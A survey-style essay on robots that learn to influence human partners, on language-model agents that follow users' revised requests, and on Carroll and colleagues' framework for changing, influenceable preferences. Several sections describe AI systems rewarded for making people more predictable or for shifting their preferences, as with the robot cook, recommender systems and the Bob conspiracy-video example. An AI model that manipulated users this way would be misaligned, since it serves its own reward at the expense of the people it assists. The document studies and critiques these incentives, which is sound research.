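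The tests of SILI used seven simulated tasks and no human participants. In a driving task, another car had learned to cut the robot off, but it would keep right in the next round if the robot passed early on the left. SILI was the only method that learned to avoid every collision.

The best evidence for the stability reward comes from a task in which a speaker names one of three destinations in a code that the robot has to learn. The speaker keeps the same code if the robot passes nearby, and otherwise may change it. Visiting the speaker is a detour, so it lowers the robot's task reward before it brings any benefit. SILI learned to make the detour after about 250 rounds. LILI began making it after about 1,250 rounds, lost task reward while doing so, and then stopped.

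However, every simulated partner was programmed to stop changing strategy if the robot behaved in a certain way. The experiments show that a robot can find such a behaviour when one exists. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some partners can't be stabilised, and leave the question of how to stabilise people to future work.

### When the partner's rule changes

LILI and SILI both assume that the partner's strategy changes but the rule behind the changes doesn't. For example, the striker always aims away from the last block. A person might instead get bored and start aiming at the same spot every time, or someone else might take over.

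In *RILI: Robustly Influencing Latent Intent*, Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) trained a robot with simulated partners who each followed one of three rules. After each round, there was a 1% chance that a partner with another rule would take over, so each stayed for about 100 rounds on average. The robot received no signal when this happened. RILI's encoder uses the last four rounds instead of one, which may help it identify the current rule as well as predict the next strategy. Across three simulated tasks, RILI coordinated with these changing partners better than SAC, LILI and SILI did.

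A follow-up by Parekh and Losey (2022), *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, varied the chance that a simulated partner's rule would change each round. At 1% and 5%, RILI performed nearly as well as a robot that could see its partner's strategy. It did worse at 20%, when a rule lasts only five rounds on average, but still outperformed the other methods.

RILI was also tested with 18 people, who each built 35 towers from four blocks that a robot arm pushed toward them. The robot's goal was to get them to build a particular tower, but they weren't told which one. If someone builds from the top down, for example, the robot can place the intended top block closest to them. A version of RILI that adapts quickly to new partners learned to get people to build the intended tower, while SILI often left all the blocks at similar distances, so people stacked them more or less at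 random.

This shows that the robot could influence people's actions, but it wasn't tested with people who change strategy on their own. Parekh and colleagues told each participant which of three building rules to follow, and nobody was replaced partway through. Their main statistical test also appears to count each person's last five towers as separate data points, which would overstate the evidence from 18 people.

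Parekh and Losey gave people more freedom in a game of tag, where they chose where to hide on a circle while a virtual robot tried to reach them. Twenty-two participants played a total of 15,000 rounds. The robot started with no experience and kept learning from one player to the next. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI. In the last 1,000 rounds, people playing against RILI also hid more often in the half of the circle where the robot started, which made them easier to catch. But each person played about 680 rounds, so the evidence of influence probably comes from only two players.

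In a second study, 11 people chose one of five coloured blocks in each round, and a robot arm tried to match their choices. RILI matched more often than LILI with ten of them. LILI reached for the middle block 86.7% of the time, whatever people did. Because LILI was so consistent, two participants who copied the robot's previous choice ended up choosing the middle block too, which made them more predictable without any stability reward.

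Parekh and Losey left SILI out of both studies. It had done worse than LILI in pilot tests with simulated people, and the tasks needed partners who kept changing strategy, which SILI is designed to prevent.

### Who gains from a predictable person

The objection to the stability reward is that the robot is rewarded whenever a person becomes more predictable, whether or not the person benefits. Wang and colleagues argue that stabilising a partner's strategy shouldn't reduce the task reward in the long run if the steady strategy is at least as good as the others. But they judge strategies by the robot's reward, not the partner's.

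Suppose a cook likes variety and alternates between smoothies and parfaits. The robot's task reward is her rating of breakfast, from 0 to 1. She rates it 0.8, but she changes recipe every morning, so with *w* at 0.5 the robot's total is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1. If the robot sets out the blender every day and never fetches the parfait glasses, she may settle for a smoothie each morning and rate breakfast 0.5, which raises the robot's total to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The robot therefore chooses the routine, even though she is less happy and her lower rating is part of its total. In this example, it does so whenever *w* is above about 0.23.

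The robot also earns the same stability reward whether she stopped switching because she found a routine she likes or because the robot made the alternative too much trouble.

The same worry has been raised about recommender systems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that they may have an incentive to make users more predictable, because that can help increase engagement, and that planning over longer periods gives them more opportunities to manipulate people. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) quotes a warning about a system that "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable" so that it knows what you will click on. Recommender systems may have this incentive by accident, while SILI's designers put it in the reward. It is a separate question whether such a system also changes what people prefer.

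Driving studies show that being predictable can be a disadvantage. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive alongside a merging car in a simulator, 20 times with each of three versions of the car. When the car was transparent and accommodating, people learned to take advantage of it and yielded less over time. A robot could presumably take advantage of a predictable person in the same way.

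Sagheb and colleagues respond to this problem by making the robot harder to predict. In their study of 20 drivers, people stayed slower over 30 encounters on each type of road than with the best-reply planner. The drivers found the car less predictable and felt they had to change their own driving more. This result counts as success under the paper's definition of influence, which requires the person's behaviour to change and the robot's reward to rise, but doesn't require the person to benefit.

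Mun and colleagues tried to limit the harm by having one version switch between transparent and unpredictable driving, depending on how recent merges had gone.

| Version | Trust (out of 7) | Comfort (out of 7) | Effect on people's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent | 5 | 5 | Held them back least |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 | Held them back more |
| Switches between the two | 3 | 4 | About the same as unpredictable |

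The scores are medians. The switching version recovered some trust without a detectable loss of influence, but people still trusted it less than the transparent car. This only partly answers the objection, because a person can trust a robot that is working against their interests.

A better reply is that influence can also help the person. In the volleyball example, both teammates want to win, and a settled habit helps them both. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that influences a person's understanding of how it moves so that they get better at operating it. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a cooperative cooking game in which a robot might put a plate near its partner to prompt them to serve the soup. In these cases the person shares the robot's aim,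 but the stability reward doesn't measure whether they do.

A designer could also limit how much the robot may steady someone's behavior. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, relative to a baseline such as minimal intervention. The cook's preferences may not have changed, so the limit would have to apply to what she makes. If she makes smoothies on half of mornings while the robot is only following instructions, the designer could withhold the stability reward once she makes them on more than 60%. The robot would need to observe her for a while before trying to influence her, and to stop influencing her from time to time in case her habits have changed for other reasons.

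## Language-model agents whose users revise the request

People usually tell a software assistant when they want something different, whereas a robot has to infer from a cook's actions that she has switched recipes. Most software assistants are now language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads the conversation, chooses the next step, and carries it out with tools such as a search engine or a code editor.

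An agent may not follow a change even when the user tells it about the change. The model's input for each reply normally contains the earlier conversation, including requirements the user has since withdrawn. Its answer should depend only on the active intent, which is the set of requirements the user still holds.

### Five kinds of change

Researchers have tested agents on five kinds of change.

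- A *reveal* adds a detail that the user hadn't mentioned. They may have wanted it all along, in which case only the agent's information changes.
- A *revision* replaces one requirement with another.
- A *withdrawal* removes a requirement and puts nothing in its place.
- A *rejected proposal* is a change that the user raises and then decides against, so the request stays as it was.
- A *task switch* gives the agent a different job that keeps some of the old details.

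Suppose someone uses an agent to arrange a dinner.

| What the user does | Kind of change | Active intent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a restaurant in Brooklyn with a garden, for Friday | Opening request | Find a restaurant: Brooklyn, garden, Friday |
| Mentions that the food must be vegan | Reveal | Find a restaurant: Brooklyn, garden, Friday, vegan |
| Asks for Queens instead of Brooklyn | Revision | Find a restaurant: Queens, garden, Friday, vegan |
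| Says the garden doesn't matter after all | Withdrawal | Find a restaurant: Queens, Friday, vegan |
| Suggests Saturday, then says to leave the day as it was | Rejected proposal | No change |
| Asks the agent to book a table | Task switch | Book a table: Queens, Friday, vegan |

Six requirements have come up in the conversation, and only three still hold. An agent that always used the latest value mentioned would get the district right and the day wrong.

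### Building conversations from single questions

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested nine models on conversations built backwards from ordinary test questions. One question asks for the name of an ancient village in a historic landmark that dates from 1350. In a conversation version, the user might first ask which landmarks near Santa Fe protect Pueblo sites, then ask for the village, give the date as 1400, and later correct it to 1350. By the last message, the user's request matches the original question, so the researchers can check the final answer in the usual way.

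The main test, from July 2026, followed the opening message with two reveals, two revisions and two task switches. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models, first when one message contained the whole task and then after the six changes.

| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Database queries | Research questions | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
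| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

GPT 5.5 went from solving nearly every math problem to missing almost one in five, but its score on software repairs fell by only six percentage points. There were just 50 software tasks, so the drop was three tasks.

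The zeros seem to result more from a limit on tool use than from misunderstanding. Most agents could make 100 tool calls after each user message, and Tack and colleagues report that several, including GPT 5.1, ran out. The agents spent most of their calls looking through the code, and fewer than 4 in 100 editing or running it. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 also tended to reach the limit, so the researchers raised it to 200 calls for these two models, which then scored 72% and 76%. GPT 5.1 might have scored well above zero with the same limit.

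Some kinds of change lowered scores more than others. On mathematics, GPT 5.5 scored 97% with two revisions and no other changes, but 87.5% with two task switches. On research questions, reveals, in which details arrive late, were the most harmful. GPT 5.5's score fell from 65% to 46% with two reveals, compared with 61% after two revisions.

Longer conversations alone didn't cause the losses. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on mathematics with three changes in four messages, and 87.5% when the researchers padded the same conversation with three repeated messages. It scored 82.0% with six changes in seven messages.

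Misunderstanding the request explains some of the errors. After each message, the researchers asked GPT 5.1 what the user now wanted. It was right 96% of the time in conversations with two revisions and 82% of the time in those with two task switches. Extra reasoning didn't help on mathematics, where the model scored 82.0% with reasoning mode on and 83.0% with it off.

### When old requirements affect the answer

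A wrong final answer doesn't show that an outdated requirement caused it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built a benchmark called IntentFlux to study that cause more directly. They represent the active intent as a set *G* of separate requirements. A reveal adds one, a withdrawal removes one, and a revision does both:

$$G_{t+1} = (G_t \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$$

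Here *g* is the old requirement and *g′* is its replacement. A program applies the edits in order, so the researchers know exactly which requirements apply at the end. The user also states some requirements and later withdraws them. The researchers include such a requirement only if obeying it would change whether the final answer passes, so an agent that still follows it loses marks.

Results reported in September 2026 cover eight models on 125 tasks, including coding, mathematics, database queries and summaries. Each figure is the share of tasks on which a model received full marks.

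| Model | Final request in one message | Few outdated requirements | Many outdated requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | 37% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 26% |
| GLM 5.2 | 58% | 37% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 22% |
| HY3 | 59% | 33% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59% | 29% | 23% |

A third of the tasks ask for summaries or descriptions of data, and full marks on these are very hard to get. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of them, so its overall score of 63% is close to the most it could have earned from the other tasks.

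More edits also make a conversation longer. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B all the final requirements in the first message, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. This control had as many turns as the version with revisions. With partial credit, the model scored 0.778 out of 1 with a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 with revisions. Extra turns therefore account for about a seventh of the loss.

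Mathematics was an exception. On those 21 problems, the score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 both in the control and with revisions. The researchers attribute the fall in the control to the model committing to an answer too early. Tack and colleagues used problems from the same collection and found that padding did not reduce GPT 5.1's performance, so the effect of length may depend on the model or on how researchers lengthen the conversation.

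### Changes the user decides against

Suppose a customer is buying four bags for $300. They ask about buying two instead, then decide against it. The total should still be $300, but a model that uses the rejected quantity of two will answer $150.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when users revise their requests. The tests, run in September, used Intent-Eval, a benchmark of 414 tasks in mathematics, coding, database queries and tool use. The results given here are averages across all eight models tested, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

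| How the user gives the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7% |
| In pieces | 55.4% |
| In pieces, with two questions that change nothing | 51.0% |
| In pieces, with a change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| In pieces, with a change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

Most of the fall, 36 points, came from splitting the task into pieces, which involves no change of mind. A rejected proposal accounted for another eight points. More than half of those eight may come from discussing the requirement further, since two harmless questions about it caused a drop of 4.4 points.

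Rejected proposals also caused errors when the whole request was in one message. Adding a proposal and its rejection to the end of a complete request lowered the average from 91.7% to 84.2%.

Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model got right when no change was proposed but wrong after a proposed change was rejected. The rejected content appeared in 60% of those wrong answers. After an accepted change, the old requirement appeared in 31% of the new wrong answers. They suggest that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in effect.

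Results varied among the newer models. Across all 414 tasks, a rejected proposal lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 63% to 54% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 61% to 58%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored even lower, 54%, after the two harmless questions, because its coding score fell sharply.

Accuracy fell further when the user repeatedly proposed and rejected changes. In tests of four models, it dropped by 21 points after four such changes, compared with 8 points after four rounds of harmless questions.

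Chen and colleagues also tried training as a remedy. They gave one copy of a model the complete, up-to-date request, and trained another copy to match its predictions from the full conversation. Across four smaller models, this raised average accuracy by 10.8 points. For rejected proposals, it raised accuracy from 31.5% to 38.6%, no better than ordinary training on examples (39.1%).

### Keeping a record of active intent

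Summarising the conversation may not help, because the summary may keep the wrong things. For example, it can mention both Brooklyn and Queens without making clear which one the user wants. Zhang and colleagues tested two existing tools that shorten conversations, and neither reliably improved on the full text.

They therefore built StateForge, which updates a list of active requirements after every user message. If the user replaces Brooklyn with Queens, StateForge should remove Brooklyn and any conclusion that depended on it, such as a shortlist of Brooklyn restaurants. The agent receives the earlier conversation, then this list, then the newest message.

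| What Qwen3.5-122B received | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0.367 |
| Conversation with a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| Compressed conversation | 0.392 |
| Full conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| Full conversation and a perfect list | 0.549 |
| Final request alone | 0.778 |

The 0.367 comes from a different run from the 0.469 in the length test, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

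Even the perfect list, which correctly states what the user wants, closes less than half of the performance gap between seeing the full conversation and seeing only the final request. The model still does much worse than when it sees the final request alone, so better tracking of changes would solve only part of the problem.

The conversation still contains the outdated requirements and the model's earlier answers based on them. The model also received the perfect list only for its final answer. The experiment can't separate these influences from each other or from the length of the conversation.

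A stronger model may gain more from a perfect reminder. When Tack and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 such a reminder on database queries with two task switches, its score rose from 65% to 75%. It scored 80% when the request came in a single message.

A simple recap may work as well as StateForge's structured list. In a re-run with similar computing budgets, Zhang and colleagues found that a plain recap scored 0.441 and StateForge 0.428, a difference well within the margin of error. Users can also give the recap themselves. In a separate test where the agent used live tools, revisions lowered its partial-credit score from 0.697 to 0.594, but the score was 0.720 when the simulated user restated the whole request at the end.

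Starting a new conversation with only the final requirements would remove the outdated text but also discard useful work. *GitHarness* (2026) saves versions of the requirements and the work done under them, much as programmers save versions of code. After a change, the agent can return to an earlier version compatible with the new request.

An agent could also ask the user to confirm what they want. In the *PersonaCUABench* tests (October 2026), users left some requirements unsaid, but even the newest models seldom asked questions. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and no other model in more than 5%. Of all the questions the models asked, 53% were about something the user had already said.

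### Changes that arrive while the agent is working

An agent can acknowledge a new goal and still do the work badly. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested three now-old models in customer-service conversations with scripted changes of goal. An agent counted as having recovered from a change if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't transfer the customer to a human. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. On a broader score that included whether the agent took the right actions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 69.9% and GPT-4o 59.5%.

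Users may also interrupt an agent partway through a task. Zou, Miao and colleagues tested this in April 2026 in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. The agent first worked on an incomplete or mistaken request. When it was 60% of the way through that attempt, the user added, corrected or withdrew a requirement.

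When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, while three open-weight models completed between 23% and 30%. Most successes came within the first ten.

Scores rose with the number of interruptions because each message contained information the agent needed. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 5% of tasks with no interruptions, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. In the comparison runs, the agent never received that information, so the results show how much the messages helped, but not how much the agent lost by getting them late.

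An example from Zou and colleagues shows why understanding a change may not be enough. An agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user said the trip should start at a place called Randyland. In the failed attempt, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" box and reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful one, it replaced the old starting point and recalculated the route before answering.

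Some newer voice agents also have trouble dropping old requests. In tests from November 2026, *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) had users change their requests while tools were still running. When the user withdrew a task, GPT Live refrained from reporting its result only 40% of the time. On average, five agents reported every result the user wanted 80% of the time when the request didn't change, but 59% of the time when the user added a task.

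### Steps the agent can keep, undo or only make up for

If the user moves the dinner to Saturday after the agent has started arranging it, what the agent should do depends partly on which steps it can undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) divides an agent's steps into four classes.

| Class | Example | After the dinner moves to Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the outside world | Looking up restaurants | Keep any results that still apply |
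| Reversible | Drafting an invitation for Friday | Delete the draft |
| Compensable | Emailing that invitation | Send a correction |
| Irreversible | Paying a deposit that nobody will refund | Accept that the money is gone |

They call steps with no outside effect *idempotent*. In ordinary computing, an idempotent step has the same effect whether a program runs it once or many times, and it can still change something.

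Compensating for a step, unlike undoing it, doesn't restore the earlier situation. Guests who received the first invitation may already have arranged a babysitter for Friday, and better planning by the agent can't unsend that email. Zhai and colleagues therefore argue that an agent's flexibility depends on how reversible its actions are. Designers can help by providing cancellation functions and delaying irreversible steps.

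Their method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with the new request. It returns to the point just before that step by undoing or compensating for everything done since, then makes a new plan. They prove that, under certain assumptions, returning to this point discards the least work needed to remove the conflict.

The proof assumes that the agent chooses a single point to return to. Suppose it has found a restaurant, added a Friday entry to the user's calendar, emailed the guests and ordered a gift for the host. When the user switches to Saturday, the method returns to the point before the email. This cancels the gift, even though it is fine on either day. The Friday calendar entry stays, and the new plan has to correct it, because the method doesn't look for conflicts among reversible steps.

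A more selective agent would keep the gift and change the calendar. In September, *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tested whether three open-weight models would suspend the affected steps and continue with the rest. The models withdrew at most 6% of the steps they should have. A robot has a similar problem when it decides which of a cook's past actions still count.

Zhai and colleagues tested their method with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 5.

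| Response to a revision | Quality | Steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137,000 |
| Cancel everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117,000 |
| Note the revision and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the revision | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |
| Know the revised request from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,000 |

Returning to the earliest conflict gave about the same quality as restarting and preserved far more work, but it used more tokens. When the user only added a requirement, noting it and carrying on worked just as well, scoring 3.63 against 3.60.

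The method discarded less than one step per run on average, which suggests that most revisions arrived soon after the conflicting step. If a revision had arrived ten steps later, the method would have discarded those ten steps too.

### Stopping work on the old request

After an agent changes its plan, the computers running the model may still be working on the old one. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, NVIDIA, October 2026) found that users could keep receiving text from a cancelled request. Over 18 cancellations on an ordinary server, 170 outdated tokens got through.

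The RETIRE system labels each piece of work with a version number. When the user changes the request, the server immediately blocks output from the old version. It then stops the old computation as soon as it safely can and reuses whatever the new version still needs. Suppose a programmer revises a request by asking a coding agent to keep an existing interface and change only the code behind it. The server can discard text written for the abandoned plan and keep its processing of the project files that both plans use.

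The researchers replayed the timing of 24 real interruptions from the busiest two minutes in a month of coding-agent use. With ordinary cancellation, users would have received 40,499 outdated tokens, and only three of the nine final requests produced any output. With RETIRE, users would have received no outdated tokens, and all nine requests made progress. In separate tests, RETIRE delivered the first token of the new answer 17% sooner.

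The agent's software still has to handle actions outside the server, such as an email it has already sent. RETIRE also can't make the model follow the new request correctly. If the new version's input still mentions a rejected idea, the model may act on it.

### Simulated users and real ones

In most of these tests, scripts or other language models played the users, and real people may change a request in different ways. The scripted messages make changes easy to spot. In the tests by Tack and colleagues, a revision might begin with "Wait, I need to correct that", and each message usually contains one kind of change. A real user might just say that the first restaurant looks a bit noisy, without making clear whether quiet is now a requirement or the comment applies only to that restaurant.

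Scripted users can also be less helpful than real ones. In most of the tests by Tack and colleagues, the user follows the script whatever the agent says. A real user who asked for Queens and received a list of Brooklyn restaurants would probably object before asking for a booking.

Many of the scripted revisions are corrections rather than changes of mind. InterruptBench defines a revision as the correction of a mistaken request, so the user's wishes may have been the same throughout. The agent has to replace the old requirement either way, but a user who has changed their mind, unlike one correcting a mistake, may still be deciding what they want.

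Studies of real users suggest that the simulations can make agents look better or worse than they are. *UserSWE* (2026) looked at 13,530 coding sessions and found that only 19% began with a user who was both clear and right about the problem. Three of the four agents it compared scored higher when a simulated user stayed clear and correct throughout, so tests with such users may be too easy.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start, which could help an agent, but they objected less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations underestimated how well agents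 did with real people on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Both comparisons used tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service test in which the user's goal stays fixed, so they don't show how well a simulation imitates someone who changes their mind.

The objection therefore applies more strongly to the exact scores than to comparisons between two versions of the same task. The length test by Zhang and colleagues is fairly good evidence that outdated requirements can cause errors, because the two long versions had the same final request and number of turns. The test can't show how often those errors would happen in ordinary use, where people may change a request once or not at all.

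The coding-agent records that NVIDIA used contain 751 interruptions in a month, so people stop agents and give them new instructions. The published analysis uses the timing of those interruptions, not what people wrote, so it doesn't show how many users had changed their minds and how many were correcting the agent.

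## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Even an assistant that tracked every change in a user's requests would have to decide whether the latest request should override earlier ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard her earlier request and help her order fast food.

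Most changes of instruction don't raise this problem. When someone moves a dinner from Brooklyn to Queens, the new request clearly replaces the old one, and the only difficulty is getting the agent to follow it. Alice's first instruction is different because it concerns her own later instructions. She expected to want the wrong thing and tried to stop herself from getting it, which is called self-binding. If the agent always follows her latest instruction, she can't bind herself, because each request for fast food cancels the rule against it, but if it always follows her first, she can never change her mind.

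The right response seems to depend on why she is asking.

- She is tempted. She still thinks she should eat better, and she will regret the burger by morning. Her first instruction was meant for this situation.
- She has changed her mind. Perhaps her health has improved, or she has thought it over and would rather enjoy her food. Holding her to the old rule would be paternalistic.
- The assistant changed her mind. In a second version of the story, its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat well. She now eats fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied.

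The message to the assistant could be the same in all three cases. Asking her whether she is sure might reveal a temptation, but it won't help in the last case, because she is sure.

### A person with several reward functions

Planners usually give a person one reward function and keep it fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change, in a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes how a machine's actions move the world from one state to the next, and how much reward each step earns. The new model adds the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which is everything in their head that affects how they judge a step:

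$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The left expression is the probability of the next state of the world and the person, given their present states and the machine's action, so the machine can change what the person wants as well as what happens to them. The right expression is the score that someone in cognitive state θ would give to one step. We can use any θ to score any step. For example, we can judge what the assistant does on a night when Alice wants a burger by the preferences she had when she gave the first instruction.

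θ includes beliefs, moods and hunger as well as preferences, because methods that learn reward functions from people's behaviour can't reliably separate them. A change in θ may therefore leave the person's underlying preferences as they were.

A policy can only be best according to some reward function, and in this model a person could come to have several. If one policy is best according to all of them, the assistant can follow it. Often no such policy exists. Carroll and colleagues call this situation *normatively ambiguous*, and the designer then has to choose which of the person's reward functions should count.

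They also argue that the mathematics may not settle that choice. In one of their two examples, a recommender system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. He doesn't want this, but once he believes the theories, he wants more of them. In the other, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has energy, she is glad of it and wants nudges on future tired days too. Modeled mathematically, the two examples have the same actions, transitions and rewards. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone can't get both results from a rule based only on those three things.

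One reply is that the model must have left something out and the designer should add it. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but doubt that anyone could list and measure everything relevant. So there may still be a right answer about Bob or Diana, but the two stories show that a designer can't expect to find it in a table of learned rewards.

Another reply is to treat θ as part of the state of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. But someone still has to decide which θ to use when scoring each step. One option is the person's current θ, and Bob's case shows what can go wrong with it.

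### Bob and the conspiracy videos

These are the rewards for each step:

| Who is judging | The system leaves Bob alone | The system shows him conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he started | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose a system interacts with a person for three steps. If it shows him conspiracy videos, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it stops showing them, he goes back to how he was before.

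| Rule | Who judges each step | Never show the videos | Always show them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he started | 30 | −300 |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | 30 | 300 |

Under real-time reward, the system shows Bob the videos, because his enthusiasm in two steps outweighs his dismay in one. If there were only two steps, it would leave him alone, because that would total 20 and showing the videos would total 0. Final reward favours the videos even over a single step, because by the time Bob judges that step, he is a conspiracy theorist and gives it 100.

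Initial reward protects Bob here only because the system began interacting with him before he believed the theories. If it had started afterwards, under the same rule it would keep showing him the videos indefinitely, and if he recovered on his own, it would try to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Their example is a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still endorses unhealthy habits of thought, and keeps encouraging them when he might otherwise have come to question them.

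The argument that the system should show Bob the videos because he gains more real-time reward than he loses assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob. Carroll and colleagues show where this assumption can lead by describing a person whose two selves both want the system to do nothing. The original self gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while the influenced self gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points. Influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so a system that maximises real-time reward would influence the person even though neither self wants it to. One could still argue that the person ends up happier, but Carroll and colleagues would have the system do nothing, because both selves prefer that.

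### The reluctant poet

A system that ignores a person's later preferences can still have a reason to change them. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His assistant could motivate him, but if he became a poet, he would hate it.

Under initial reward, the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there because that is what he wanted at the start. Once his preferences change, he scores each step at −10, but the rule doesn't count those scores. The assistant makes him dislike poetry as an unintended side effect of giving him what he asked for.

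Carroll and colleagues count such side effects as influence. By their definition, a policy influences a person's reward function if the person's cognitive states develop differently than if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy for that objective does this.

Derek did say he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so one could defend helping him start, but refusing to let him stop is harder to justify.

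### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing a policy π (pi). Most of them differ only in whose reward function scores each step. In these formulas, *r*<sub>θ</sub>(*t*) is the score that θ gives to step *t*, *H* is the number of steps, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of doing nothing:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Real-time:}\quad & \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_t}(t)\\
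\text{Final:}\quad & \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_H}(t)\\
\text{Initial:}\quad & \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_0}(t)\\
\text{Natural shifts:}\quad & \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, r_\theta(t)\\
\text{Constrained real-time:}\quad & \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta_t}(t)\ \ \text{where}\ \ P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\\
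\text{Myopic:}\quad & \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\, r_{\theta_t}(t)\ \ \text{at each step separately}\\
\text{Privileged:}\quad & \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_{\theta^*}(t)\ \ \text{for one chosen}\ \theta^*\\
\text{ParetoUD:}\quad & \text{a Pareto-efficient } \pi \text{ where } V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \text{ for every } \theta
\end{aligned}$$

𝔼 means the average over what might happen. In the last line, *V*<sub>θ</sub>(π) is the total score that θ would give to policy π. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*, meaning that every self likes the policy at least as much as inaction. A policy that passes this test is Pareto-efficient if it can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

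| Objective | The case for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier self, so manipulation pays |
| Initial | Later preferences don't count, so there seems to be no reason to change them | Locks people in, and can still change them and make them unhappy |
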